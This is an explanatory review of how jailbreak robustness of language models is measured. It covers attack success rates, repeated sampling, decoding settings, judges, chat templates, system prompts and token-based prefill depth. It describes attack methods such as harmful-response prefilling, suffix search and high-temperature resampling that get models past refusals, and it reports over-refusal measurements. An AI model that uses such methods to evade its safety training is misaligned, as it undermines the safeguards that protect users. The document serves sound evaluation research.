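# Comparing the Safety Robustness of Language Models with Different Templates, Tokenizers and Judges

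## What a safety-robustness score measures and when two scores can be compared

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, which gives it general abilities. Instruction and safety training then teaches it to answer users helpfully and to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Safety robustness is how hard it is to make a model depart from the safe behaviour it was trained to show. An attempt to do this is called an attack, and a successful attack is called a jailbreak.

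Researchers and developers measure safety robustness to compare models, rank attacks, or check whether a change in training helped. The most common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful prompts for which a judge decides that an attempt to obtain harmful output succeeded. Scores from different papers are often not comparable. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the field has no standard for tokenizers, chat templates or numerical precision, and that papers often don't report them clearly. Prompt sets and judges also vary.

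Much of the evidence about these differences comes from small models with freely downloadable weights, some as old as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Experiments on such models are good evidence about how the measurements behave, but not about how safe today's models are.

### How testers produce a score

A safety-robustness test starts with a list of harmful prompts, typically 100 to 500 according to Beyer and colleagues. Each prompt asks for something a safe model should refuse, such as help with a phishing website. The tester either sends the prompt unchanged or first alters it with an attack method, for instance by rewording it or adding text.

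Before a request reaches a chat model, software wraps it in a chat template, the fixed text and special tokens that mark the system, user and assistant turns of a conversation. The native template is the one the model's developer recommends. Many testers also include a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's first message. A tokenizer then cuts the combined text into tokens, the units the model reads and writes. Some attacks operate only at this stage, on tokens instead of words.

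The model writes its response one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt yields the same response every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The software divides each token's raw score by a setting called temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Other settings limit the draw to the k most probable tokens (top-k), or to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (top-p). A random seed fixes the sequence of draws.

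A judge then decides whether the response counts as harmful. The judge can be a person, a rule or another model. The crudest rule is refusal string matching, which counts a response as safe if it contains a listed phrase such as "I cannot" and otherwise as a success for the attack. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that different judges define success differently. All judges also make mistakes, which two rates describe. The true positive rate is the share of truly harmful responses that a judge labels harmful, and the false positive rate is the share of truly harmless responses that it labels harmful. The tester then combines the verdicts into a single ASR, and this step can change the result more than any earlier one.

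Some safety-robustness scores measure something other than success rates over prompts. In a prefill test, the tester writes the opening words of a response, the model continues from them, and the score is how often the model returns to safe behaviour. Such tests probe alignment depth, which is how far into a response safety training still governs what a model writes, or how firmly it does so against interference. Another score is the divergence between a model's token probabilities and those of its base checkpoint, the weights after pretraining and before instruction and safety training. Computing it requires the base checkpoint, which some developers never release. A third score is fine-tuning effort, the amount of further training needed to undo the safety training.

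### The quantity behind the number

An ASR of 0.40 describes particular prompts, responses and verdicts, but the claim that one model is less safe than another also covers prompts nobody has tried. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) use statistics and measurement theory from the social sciences to examine the inference from ASRs to such a claim. They treat an ASR as an estimate of a target quantity, or estimand, which is the true probability that an attack of a given kind succeeds. Comparing the safety of two models means comparing their target quantities, and the ASRs are only evidence about those quantities.

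A target quantity needs a definition, which has these parts:

- success criteria s, which assign 1 to a response that really is undesirable, given the prompt, and 0 to any other; one can think of s as an expert's considered ruling on whether the response breaks a stated policy;
- a distribution 𝒟 of harmful prompts, from which the test prompts are a sample;
- conditions C, covering what the attacker knows, may do and can spend.

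A rule for aggregation completes it, by turning verdicts on separate responses into one verdict per prompt. In the simplest case there is one response per prompt. If L(P) is the response of model L to prompt P, the target quantity is

α = Pr[ s(L(P); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from 𝒟.

The tester has no direct access to s or to 𝒟. A judge J stands in for the criteria and a list of n prompts stands in for the distribution, which gives

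ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(Pᵢ); Pᵢ).

Chouldechova and colleagues then state two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of scores A and B. Conceptual coherence holds if comparing α_A with α_B would itself support the claim being made. If the claim is that one model is safer than another, the straightforward way to meet this condition is to vary only the model and keep s, 𝒟, C and the aggregation rule the same. Measurement validity holds if ASR_A is a valid measurement of α_A and ASR_B of α_B, meaning that the judge tracks s and the prompts represent 𝒟.

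Chouldechova and colleagues use a clinical trial as an analogy. Suppose researchers compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Even with accurate patient records and an enormous sample, the comparison would be worthless because the two survival rates are different quantities. They show that published jailbreak comparisons make this kind of error, which no competent medical study would make.

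Running an identical procedure on both models is not enough to satisfy the conditions. If a developer has trained on the test questions since the last evaluation, the same benchmark no longer measures the same thing. An identical procedure is also not always necessary, because a fair test of one system in English and French needs different prompts in each language under a common definition of harm. A success criterion can be perfectly exact and still have nothing to do with safety, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' example, "The response contains the word 'hibiscus'."

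The authors acknowledge that their argument has a limited scope. Much adversarial testing aims to find examples of bad behaviour, and for that purpose a single genuine success proves that a weakness exists, whatever the success rate. They also exclude attacks that fine-tune a model or need access to its weights, because these require a different formal setup.

### One response or any of many

One clear failure of conceptual coherence is a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.89 for their own method, which changes the decoding settings, and 0.31 for an established method that uses an automated search to find text to add to the prompt. They concluded that their method was more effective.

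The two numbers come from different procedures. For the search method, Huang's team ran 500 search steps per prompt, generated one response from the final result, and judged it. For their own method, they generated eight responses under each of 49 decoding settings, or 392 per prompt. A scoring model then picked the response it rated most harmful, and the judge evaluated that one.

The 0.31 is a one-shot ASR, in which each prompt gets one final response and the judge labels only that response. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the 0.89 as an any-of-K ASR with K = 392, in which a prompt counts as a success if the judge labels at least one of K responses harmful. This is a simplification, because the scoring model could pick a response that the judge labels harmless when the judge would have labeled another one harmful. In their runs, choosing with the scoring model lowered the ASR only modestly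 compared with choosing by the judge. Papers also call any-of-K scores many-trial, cumulative or Top-1, but Top-1 is ambiguous because some authors use it for the ASR of the single best attack variant across all prompts.

The number of tries per prompt, K, can greatly change the measured success rate even when the model and the attack stay the same. If every response to a prompt has the same independent probability p of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful response in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01, a one-shot test would almost always record a refusal, but a test with 392 tries would record a successful attack with probability 0.98. The table applies the formula to other cases and also shows p^10, the probability of meeting the stricter requirement that all ten of ten responses be harmful.

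| Chance that one response is harmful | At least one of 10 | At least one of 50 | At least one of 392 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 35% |

The reported figures therefore don't show which of the two methods is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which the search method counts as successful if any of 392 candidates from its 500 steps works.

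Both kinds of score are legitimate, a one-shot ASR for a user who asks once and an any-of-K ASR for an attacker who can keep asking. Extra tries are still risky for that attacker because, as Beyer and colleagues observe, a provider may notice a stream of near-identical requests. Any-of-K scores also accumulate the judge's false positives. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, the same arithmetic gives a perfectly safe model an any-of-392 ASR of 0.98.

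Changing K, the limit on responses per prompt, can reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model. An attack that rewords the prompt scored 64% with up to 25 responses per prompt, while one that wraps it in fiction scored 32% with a single response. When both were limited to five responses per prompt, the rewording attack fell to 16% and the fictional one rose to 66%. The new setup also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole change. The experiment used 50 prompts and one run.

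The tries can also differ from one another. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran one attack on Mistral-7B in nine settings with 100 prompts. The most successful setting had an ASR of 69%, and the average across settings was 39.7%, while the attack succeeded on 88% of the prompts under at least one setting. A paper could accurately report any of these figures as the attack's success rate, but they measure different quantities.

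### Decoding settings and repeated sampling

Huang's team had read their results as evidence that some decoding settings make a model more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by separating the effect of the setting from the effect of many tries. They drew 49 responses to each of the same 100 prompts under each of the 49 settings, and later added two higher temperatures. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot ASR stayed near 0.2 under most settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 ASR rose with temperature. For the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the one-shot ASR also rose noticeably with temperature, so the 13B result does not hold for every model.

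The any-of-K score can rise while the average stays the same, because it depends on how the risk is spread over the prompts. If 20 prompts out of 100 always produce a harmful response and the other 80 never do, the one-shot ASR and the any-of-49 ASR are both 0.2. If every prompt instead produces a harmful response one time in five, the one-shot ASR is still 0.2, but the any-of-49 ASR is practically 1. Higher temperatures moved Llama 2 partway from the first pattern towards the second. Many prompts became less likely to produce a harmful response on a given try, but a larger number went from effectively no chance to a small one, and with 49 tries a small chance is enough to produce one.

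Repeating the unaltered prompt is therefore a serious baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from a large comparison of 17 attack methods, which had scored the attacks on roughly any-of-50 terms but the unaltered prompts on one-shot terms. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the comparison reported an ASR of 0.31 for the one-shot baseline and 0.88 for the best attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues asked each unaltered question 50 times at temperature 2.0, the any-of-50 ASR was 0.83. Their judge was not identical to the original one, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little, but the number of tries could account for most of the apparent advantage of many attacks over the baseline.

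Temperature 2.0 is higher than ordinary products use. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment at 0.8, the default of a popular program for running models locally. Llama 2 7B had a one-shot ASR of zero on their 50 unaltered requests under all three judges. After 100 repeats per request, the any-of-100 ASR was 100% by refusal string matching, 80% by a trained classifier and 50% by a language model with written scoring instructions. String matching counted some incoherent responses as successes because they lacked a refusal phrase. An informal reading by hand put the any-of-100 ASR near 42%, which suggests that repeated sampling does raise the ASR and that the size of the increase depends heavily on the judge.

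Repetition can also lower a score if the tester requires consistent results. In experiments by Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) of Qualcomm, ASRs fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when a judge had to return a harmful verdict ten times out of ten; one attack went from 96% to 80%. The fall disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so they attributed it to randomness in the judge. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper gives the number of prompts as ten in one place and 1,000 in another. The paper also describes prompts from an attack with a published ASR of 80% that worked in only five of ten attempts, but the two figures come from different models, so they don't measure a decline.

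*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much models' responses to harmful prompts vary without any attack. Four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, with five seeds per temperature. A judge classified each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts changed category at least once in the 20 runs. When only the seed varied, the average share that changed was 7.8% at temperature 0 and about 19% at temperature 1.0. Part of this variation is again judge noise. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single response matched the verdict from many samples 92.5% of the time.

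Larsen concludes that one response per prompt is insufficient for a safety evaluation. This holds when the goal is to learn which prompts are fragile or how a model holds up under repeated attempts, but it is too strong for a one-shot ASR over many prompts. One random response per prompt already gives an unbiased estimate of the average judged success rate at that setting, and mistaken verdicts in opposite directions partly cancel across prompts.

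Beyer and colleagues describe greedy decoding as the dominant choice in robustness research. They object that deployed chatbots mostly use sampling, so a greedy score describes a model under conditions that few users meet, and that a model that looks robust under greedy decoding may still produce harmful text a significant fraction of the time when sampled. Setting the temperature to zero also does not guarantee repeatable output. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature 0 and found exact-match rates of 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

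### Random error and systematic error

Suppose that two scores do estimate the same kind of quantity. Each still rests on a finite sample of prompts, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error measures the typical size of this random error. For a proportion p from n independent prompts it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

Beyer and colleagues give an example with 75 successes in 150 prompts, so the ASR is 0.50 and the standard error is 0.0408. Using the exact Clopper-Pearson method, they get a 95% confidence interval of 0.417 to 0.583. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated studies. The textbook shortcut of 1.96 standard errors either side gives nearly the same interval here, 0.420 to 0.580, but it is unreliable near 0 and 1, where many safety scores lie. For no successes in 50 prompts, the shortcut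 gives an interval of zero width, while the exact method gives an interval from 0 to about 7%.

Halving the width of a score's confidence interval takes four times as many prompts. Estimating a rate near one half to within one percentage point either way, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 prompts. Differences between models are even harder to estimate precisely. If one model scores 0.60 and another 0.50 on separate sets of 150 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 0.057, so the gap of 0.10 could be due to chance.

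Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends giving both models the same prompts and analysing the difference prompt by prompt, which takes little extra work. Suppose that on 150 shared prompts the attack succeeds against only the weaker model 20 times and against only the stronger model 5 times, with the same outcome for both on the other 125. The gap is still 0.10, but its standard error drops to about 0.032, which puts the gap about three standard errors from zero. The standard error drops because prompts that are easy or hard for both models no longer add noise.

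Responses to the same prompt resemble each other, so 49 responses to each of 100 prompts are not equivalent to 4,900 independent observations. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, cites Miller for the point that standard errors accounting for this clustering can be more than three times as large as those that ignore it. Messing (2026), according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines to be 40 to 60% too small. With m responses to each of n prompts, the variance of an average one-shot ASR is (B + W/m)/n, where B is the variance in success probability between prompts and W is the average variance between responses to the same prompt. More responses per prompt reduce only the W term. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier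 numbers. One reason, under the framework of target quantities, is that the steadier number estimates the success rate of a differently configured system.

A confidence interval accounts only for random error. Systematic error pushes a score in one direction however large the sample is. It arises when the judge misclassifies responses because of one model's style, when some of the "harmful" prompts are harmless, or when the template differs from the one in real use. Suppose such an error raises a true rate of 0.40 to a score of 0.50. With 50 prompts, the interval is roughly ±0.14, from 0.36 to 0.64, which still includes the true rate. With 15,000 prompts, it narrows to ±0.008 and excludes the true rate.

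Beyer and colleagues concede that small prompt sets can be adequate when the effect is large, but this is true only for random error. On a set of 100 prompts, the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 on Llama 2 13B Chat would be about ten standard errors. It would easily pass a significance test, even though one score gives the attack 392 chances per prompt and the other gives it one.

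## Chat templates and system prompts

Chat templates differ between model families. If someone types "Explain how tides work", the software that runs Llama 2-Chat puts one special marker before these words and another after them, and the model begins its response after the closing marker. The software that runs Alpaca, an instruction-following model from 2023, uses ordinary English instead. It adds a sentence saying that an instruction follows, then a heading, the request, and a second heading for the response. The two models therefore receive different text for the same request, including different text immediately before the response.

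The markers indicate to Llama 2-Chat that it should follow an instruction. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains that without them, the model may treat the words as a text to continue. Safety training also uses a template, and if every refusal in the training data appears in the same one, the model may learn to refuse mainly when that template is present.

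The template's position is another reason to expect problems when it is missing or altered. According to *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025), what a model has learned about safety appears mainly in the probabilities of the first few response tokens. The template ends immediately before those tokens, so changing it could have a large effect. This is an inference, but Leong, Yin and colleagues make a similar claim in the title of a 2025 paper cited in *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (2026), which says that safety mechanisms "tend to be anchored in the template region".

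A system prompt changes the input more openly than a chat template does, because it can tell the model how to behave. Meta published a safety prompt that asks Llama 2-Chat to be helpful, respectful and honest, and used it in every evaluation of the model in its technical report.

### One model in six configurations

Beyer and colleagues measured how such choices affect one model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024). They took the first 100 of the 400 harmful prompts in HarmBench, a public collection, and ran an automated search for text to add to each one. They judged a response at every search step, so the results are any-of-K ASRs. A filter rejected added text that an ordinary user could not have submitted. Between runs they changed the template, the filter, or the precision of the model's weights, which are usually stored at 16 bits but take less memory at 8.

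| Template | Filter | Weights | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's recommended template | Strict | 16-bit | 0.77 |
| Hugging Face default | Strict | 16-bit | 0.85 |
| Meta's recommended template | Standard | 16-bit | 0.78 |
| Meta's recommended template | Wider range of characters | 16-bit | 0.73 |
| Meta's recommended template | Strict | 8-bit | 0.71 |
| No system message | Strict | 16-bit | 0.47 |

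Hugging Face distributes open models and a widely used library for running them, so testers who don't change the template get its default. Beyer and colleagues think a researcher might choose any of the six configurations in good faith.

Some of the differences could be due to chance. If we treat each ASR as coming from a separate sample of 100 prompts, the gap between 0.77 and 0.85 is about 1.4 standard errors, which is not significant, while the gap between 0.77 and 0.47 is about 4.4 and very unlikely to be chance. The paper also reports a 14% lower ASR for the 8-bit model, but this compares 0.71 with 0.85, from runs that differ in template as well as precision. With Meta's template in both runs, the difference is six percentage points, or about one standard error.

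Every run used the same prompts, so a paired test is the right one. It requires the number of prompts whose outcome changed in each direction, which can't be calculated from the overall rates. If only eight prompts changed between Meta's template and the Hugging Face default, all of them towards success, chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. The same two rates could also result from 23 changes towards success and 15 away from it, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 26% of the time. The template effect in this experiment is therefore unresolved, but the system-message effect stays above three standard errors under every pattern of changes that fits the rates.

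Surprisingly, removing the recommended system message made the model look much safer. Beyer and colleagues use the result to argue that testers should follow developers' instructions about system prompts, but they don't explain why it happened. The configuration may affect the attack as well as the model. The attack's search works against the exact text the model reads, so changing that text may make the search harder without making the model more likely to refuse. If so, testing with unaltered requests could rank the configurations differently.

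### With and without a template

Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, ran a simpler comparison as a side experiment. They sent 210 complete harmful questions to two models, with and without the chat template. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the template lowered the ASR from 32.9% to 16.7%. For Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, it raised the ASR from 24.3% to 42.4%.

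Each change is nearly four standard errors even on an unpaired test, so random error is unlikely to explain either. The models' ranking also reverses, since Qwen3-4B looks somewhat safer without templates, although that gap is only about two standard errors, and Llama looks much safer with them. The absolute attack success rates (ASRs) depend on the scoring threshold, and the study counted any harmfulness score above zero as a success. In a check across its models, raising the threshold to 0.5 cut the ASR for complete questions from 26.4% to 13.8%.

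Kim and colleagues write that templates generally improve robustness, but their own Qwen result contradicts this. A template could plausibly prompt a model to refuse, but it could also prompt the model to answer the question more competently, which gives a judge more harmful content to find. The larger effect could well differ between models. The template may also have switched on a mode in which Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before answering, and a judge that read this reasoning would have had more text to score.

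### Fine-tuning under one template and testing under another

Templates matter even more after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a released model to a particular use. Lyu's team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on school mathematics problems unrelated to harmful requests. They trained separate copies under different templates and tested each copy under all of them. The test set had 400 direct harmful requests from categories in which fine-tuned models often fail. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success. The model is old, but the experiment shows how much a score can depend on the template when the weights stay the same.

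| Version of Llama 2-Chat | Tested in Alpaca template | Tested in native markers | Tested in native markers with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.25% | 2.75% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned in Alpaca template | 57.50% | 4.92% | 0.08% |
| Fine-tuned in native markers | 33.50% | 11.00% | 1.08% |

The copy fine-tuned in the Alpaca template could appear to be one of the least safe models in a comparison or one of the safest, depending on the template used in testing. The test template also changes how the two fine-tuned copies rank. The copy fine-tuned in native markers looks safer when both are tested in the Alpaca template (33.5% against 57.5%), but less safe when both are tested in native markers (11.0% against 4.9%). These figures are averages over three training runs, and the variation between runs was far too small to produce the reversal.

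Lyu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning weakens safety most on inputs in the format used for fine-tuning. The copy fine-tuned and tested with the safety prompt had an ASR of 18.1%, compared with 11.0% for the copy fine-tuned and tested in native markers alone. They recommend fine-tuning without the safety prompt and adding it at deployment, which gave the 1.08% ASR in the table. That combination scored 30.0% on the mathematics test, compared with 33.4% without the prompt at either stage.

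Safety tests of a fine-tuned model should therefore use the chat template it will be deployed with. Testers who use the original developer's template instead may miss most of the damage that fine-tuning did to the model's safety.

The choice of prompts can also hide the effect of a template. On AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful requests, the original Llama 2-Chat produced at most one successful response under any template. Someone who tested only on AdvBench would have concluded that the template made no difference to this model.

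### What a system prompt changes

A safety prompt can lower a model's ASR just by making the model refuse more requests, both safe and unsafe. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested for this effect in 13 models, with 72 system prompts and with none. The prompts stressed different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing, or asking for clarification, and ranged from vague to explicit. Ten of the models received 600 unsafe requests and 250 safe requests that look sensitive.

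The analysis comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and FA the share of safe requests that it refuses. The two measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [ z(H) + z(FA) ],

where z converts a share into the corresponding position on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily, whether or not the request is unsafe.

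System prompts mostly changed c. It averaged 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing, and it was lower under the refusing prompts for all 13 models. The average d′ varied much less, from roughly 2.25 to 2.46 across the types of prompt that differed significantly. More explicit prompts also made models more inclined to refuse but did not reliably change d′.

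For a model with a d′ of 2.37, about the average in the study, moving c from 0.553 to 0.302 raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81% and refusals of safe requests from about 4% to 7%. A test with only harmful prompts would show the first change as an improvement in safety and would not measure the second. Two models tested under different system prompts may therefore differ in ASR even if they are equally good at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

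These measurements have weaknesses. The analysis counts a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a non-refusal, even when it is a good response to an unsafe request. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified the responses, and its final labels matched those of one human rater on only 69% of a sample of 105. Because of the cost, the three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received 28 to 30 requests each, which is far too few to rank them. The larger effect on c did hold up when Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted all 13 models to the same 28 requests.

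The same change in wording can also affect models differently, which can change their safety ranking. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) tested a default and a short safety prompt on 100 malicious instructions. Vicuna complied with 10% of them under the default prompt and 29% under the short one, whereas Orca-2's rate fell from 22% to 5%. The choice of prompt therefore determined which of the two models looked safer, even though both prompts told the model to be safe. Compliance rose from 31% to 70% for Mistral's first instruction model, while Llama 2-Chat stayed at or below 1% with either prompt.

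Rankings sometimes stay the same even when refusal rates change greatly. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured refusals of biology research questions, many of them harmless, so a high rate is not a sign of safety. They tested four alternative system prompts on five models with 36 questions. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points and those of the other three by 26.7 to 86.7 points, but the order of the providers stayed the same.

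### Reasoning text and hosting services

Many recent models write out their reasoning before a final answer, and some have a template setting that turns this on or off. Testers must decide whether the judge sees this reasoning. If a model describes a dangerous method in its reasoning and then refuses, a judge that sees only the final answer records a refusal, while one that sees the whole output may record a successful attack. Beyer and colleagues recommend judging the full response up to the marker that ends the model's turn. This works for ordinary chat models, but it doesn't settle whether reasoning hidden from the user counts as part of the response.

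Current comparisons provide little evidence of how much the reasoning mode itself matters. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests, the two models with the lowest d′ were both distilled reasoning models, which learn from reasoning text written by a larger model. One of them, built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, had a d′ of 0.98, compared with 2.29 for Llama-3.3-70B. The reasoning mode may explain the low scores, but the extra training may also explain them, since Lyu's results show that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. If the judge saw the reasoning text, that could also have lowered the scores.

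*MinorBench* (2025) tests whether models refuse questions unsuitable for children. With no child-safety instructions, most of its six models refused fewer than 10% of the questions. Adding such instructions to the system prompt sharply raised refusal rates for nearly all the models, but reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini still refused less consistently under the stricter prompts. This comparison is also between different models, so it can't isolate the effect of reasoning. A cleaner experiment would turn reasoning on and off in the same weights and score the reasoning and the answer separately.

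When a company sells access to a model it hosts, the tester sends plain messages and the company's software applies the template. The company may also filter requests before they reach the model, or filter the model's responses. The same open weights could therefore get different safety scores on two hosting services, and testers may be unable to see the differences in setup.

Evidence on the size of this effect is thin and indirect. In the full *RefusalBench* study of 19 models, Anthropic's models refused far more often than the others. Weidener and colleagues attribute this to the way users reach the models, not to the weights, because 99.8% of the Anthropic refusals had the same reason code and seemed to follow a few standard forms. This uniformity is some evidence for their explanation, but safety training could also teach a model to refuse in standard forms. Sending the same requests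 to the same model through two services would test the explanation more directly.

Weidener's team documented their setup unusually well. They published the exact system prompt, a neutral 113-character description of a biology research assistant, and the channel through which each provider received it. Many papers on safety robustness don't make clear whether they used no system message, a default one, or a custom one. Beyer and colleagues add that template mistakes rarely cause an obvious error. The model still produces fluent text, so finding the mistake, which may be as small as a missing white-space token, usually means checking each model by hand.

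### Identical format or native template

Researchers agree that a fair comparison tests models under the same conditions, but they interpret this in two ways. Some put identical text around every request. Others give each model its native template and the system prompt its developer recommends, so the conditions are the same only in that every model runs as intended.

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) used the same Alpaca-style template for four chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Phi-3 families. It investigated which internal layers of a model recognise harmful requests, and a shared template keeps differences in the surrounding text from affecting that comparison.

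Security is also a good reason to use the same format for every model. A system prompt is not part of a model's weights, so anyone who downloads an open model can delete the prompt or change the template. If a low ASR depends on safety instructions in the prompt, those instructions offer no protection against someone who removes them. Testing every model with the same input avoids attributing the prompt's effect to the weights.

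But the same text can be closer to one model's training data than to another's. The original Llama 2-Chat did far worse in the Alpaca template than with its own markers. A model trained on many Alpaca-style examples might lose much less in that test and look safer only because the format suited it. Leaving out the template also affects models differently, as the opposite results for Llama and Qwen show. A score in a common format reflects both a model's safety training and its tolerance for that format, so one test can't separate the two.

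Supporters of native templates can reply that almost nobody uses a chat model with another model's template. Developers train and test safety in the native template, and products use it. A failure with a non-native template may therefore reflect the tester's setup more than any risk to users. Beyer and colleagues take this side, urging testers to follow developers' recommendations.

But a developer's recommendation can be ambiguous. Beyer and colleagues ran Llama 2-Chat without a system prompt, which they described as the recommended setup. Lyu's team also followed Meta's recommendation, but took it to include the safety prompt from the technical report. Adding this prompt lowered the ASR on their 400 requests only from 2.75% to 0%, but it cut the model's score on the mathematics test from 20.3% to 6.5%, a large loss of usefulness that a safety score alone would not show.

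The target quantities of the two approaches have different conditions C. The native setup measures how safe a model is as shipped, which a company needs to know when choosing a model for its customers. Researchers who study training, and anyone worried about altered copies of open models, are more interested in how the weights behave on a given input, which a common format measures. Because one format can favour one model family, a general claim about the weights requires testing several formats, including each model's native template. Protocols that fix a single template make scores easier to compare, but they also determine which of these properties the scores can measure.

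Weidener and colleagues combined the two approaches by giving every model the same system prompt through its provider's own mechanism. This keeps each model's familiar template and removes differences in the instructions. It suits a business that will write its own system prompt whichever model it buys, although the result holds only for prompts like the one tested. They decided against using no system prompt because pilot runs without one showed more variation between models on harmless questions. Someone who wants to know how models differ when customers leave the system prompt blank would need to measure that variation.

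## Tokenizers and measures counted in tokens

Models differ in their tokenizers as well as their chat templates. Developers usually build a tokenizer by collecting frequent strings of characters from a large body of text until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, which varies widely between models. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) lists 32,000 tokens for Llama 2, 128,000 for Llama 3 and about 256,000 for Google's Gemma.

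A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary has room for longer strings, so it usually splits English text into fewer tokens. In an invented example, one tokenizer has a token for each word in "Explain phishing emails" and produces three tokens. Another has no token for "phishing", so it splits the word into "ph" and "ishing" and produces four.

Many safety measures use tokens as their unit. A paper may report how many tokens of harmful text a model can recover from, how far training shifted the probability of each token, or what a judge found in the first 512 tokens of a response. The same number of tokens can cover different amounts of text in different models.

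### Alignment depth in tokens and in characters

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, define depth as the number of tokens from the start of the response. To test a model at depth d, they prefilled its response with the first d tokens of a harmful response from a deliberately misaligned model, then looked for a refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens. On AdvBench, a 25-token prefill cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10%, even for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25% after a 100-token prefill.

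Suppose one model's tokenizer averages 4 characters per token and another's averages 3.2. A harmful prefill of 100 characters is then 25 tokens for the first model and about 31 for the second. If each model can recover from 25 tokens of harmful text, the first can recover from 100 characters and the second from only 80. The choice of unit can even reverse a ranking. If the second model can recover from 28 tokens, it looks more robust than the first when measured in tokens but less robust when measured in characters, because its 28 tokens contain only about 90 characters.

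This problem doesn't undermine the main finding of Zhang and colleagues, because refusal rates collapsed so early and completely. It matters more when comparing two models whose refusal rates fall at similar depths, because the difference between their tokenizers could affect the comparison as much as the difference in their safety. Testers can give every model the same harmful text by cutting the prefills once, either with a single tokenizer or at a fixed character position.

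Converting a published depth to characters is simple if the text is available. The tester turns the first k tokens back into text and counts:

depth in characters = length(t₁) + length(t₂) + … + length(tₖ).

Multiplying k by an average number of characters per token gives an approximation, since computer code and rare names usually take more tokens than plain prose of the same length. Bytes are the other common unit. In UTF-8, the standard way to store text, an English letter takes one byte, a Russian letter two and most Chinese characters three. The tester can divide a total summed over tokens, such as divergence from the base checkpoint, by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens.

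Measures counted in tokens can be compared directly within one model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe text at each token position up to 128 in 200 responses. A new training method raised the average suppression across three models from 3.3 to 9.0 at positions 20 to 100. Both training methods share a tokenizer within each model, so the improvement is meaningful. Comparing the three models would require knowing how much text those positions cover in each.

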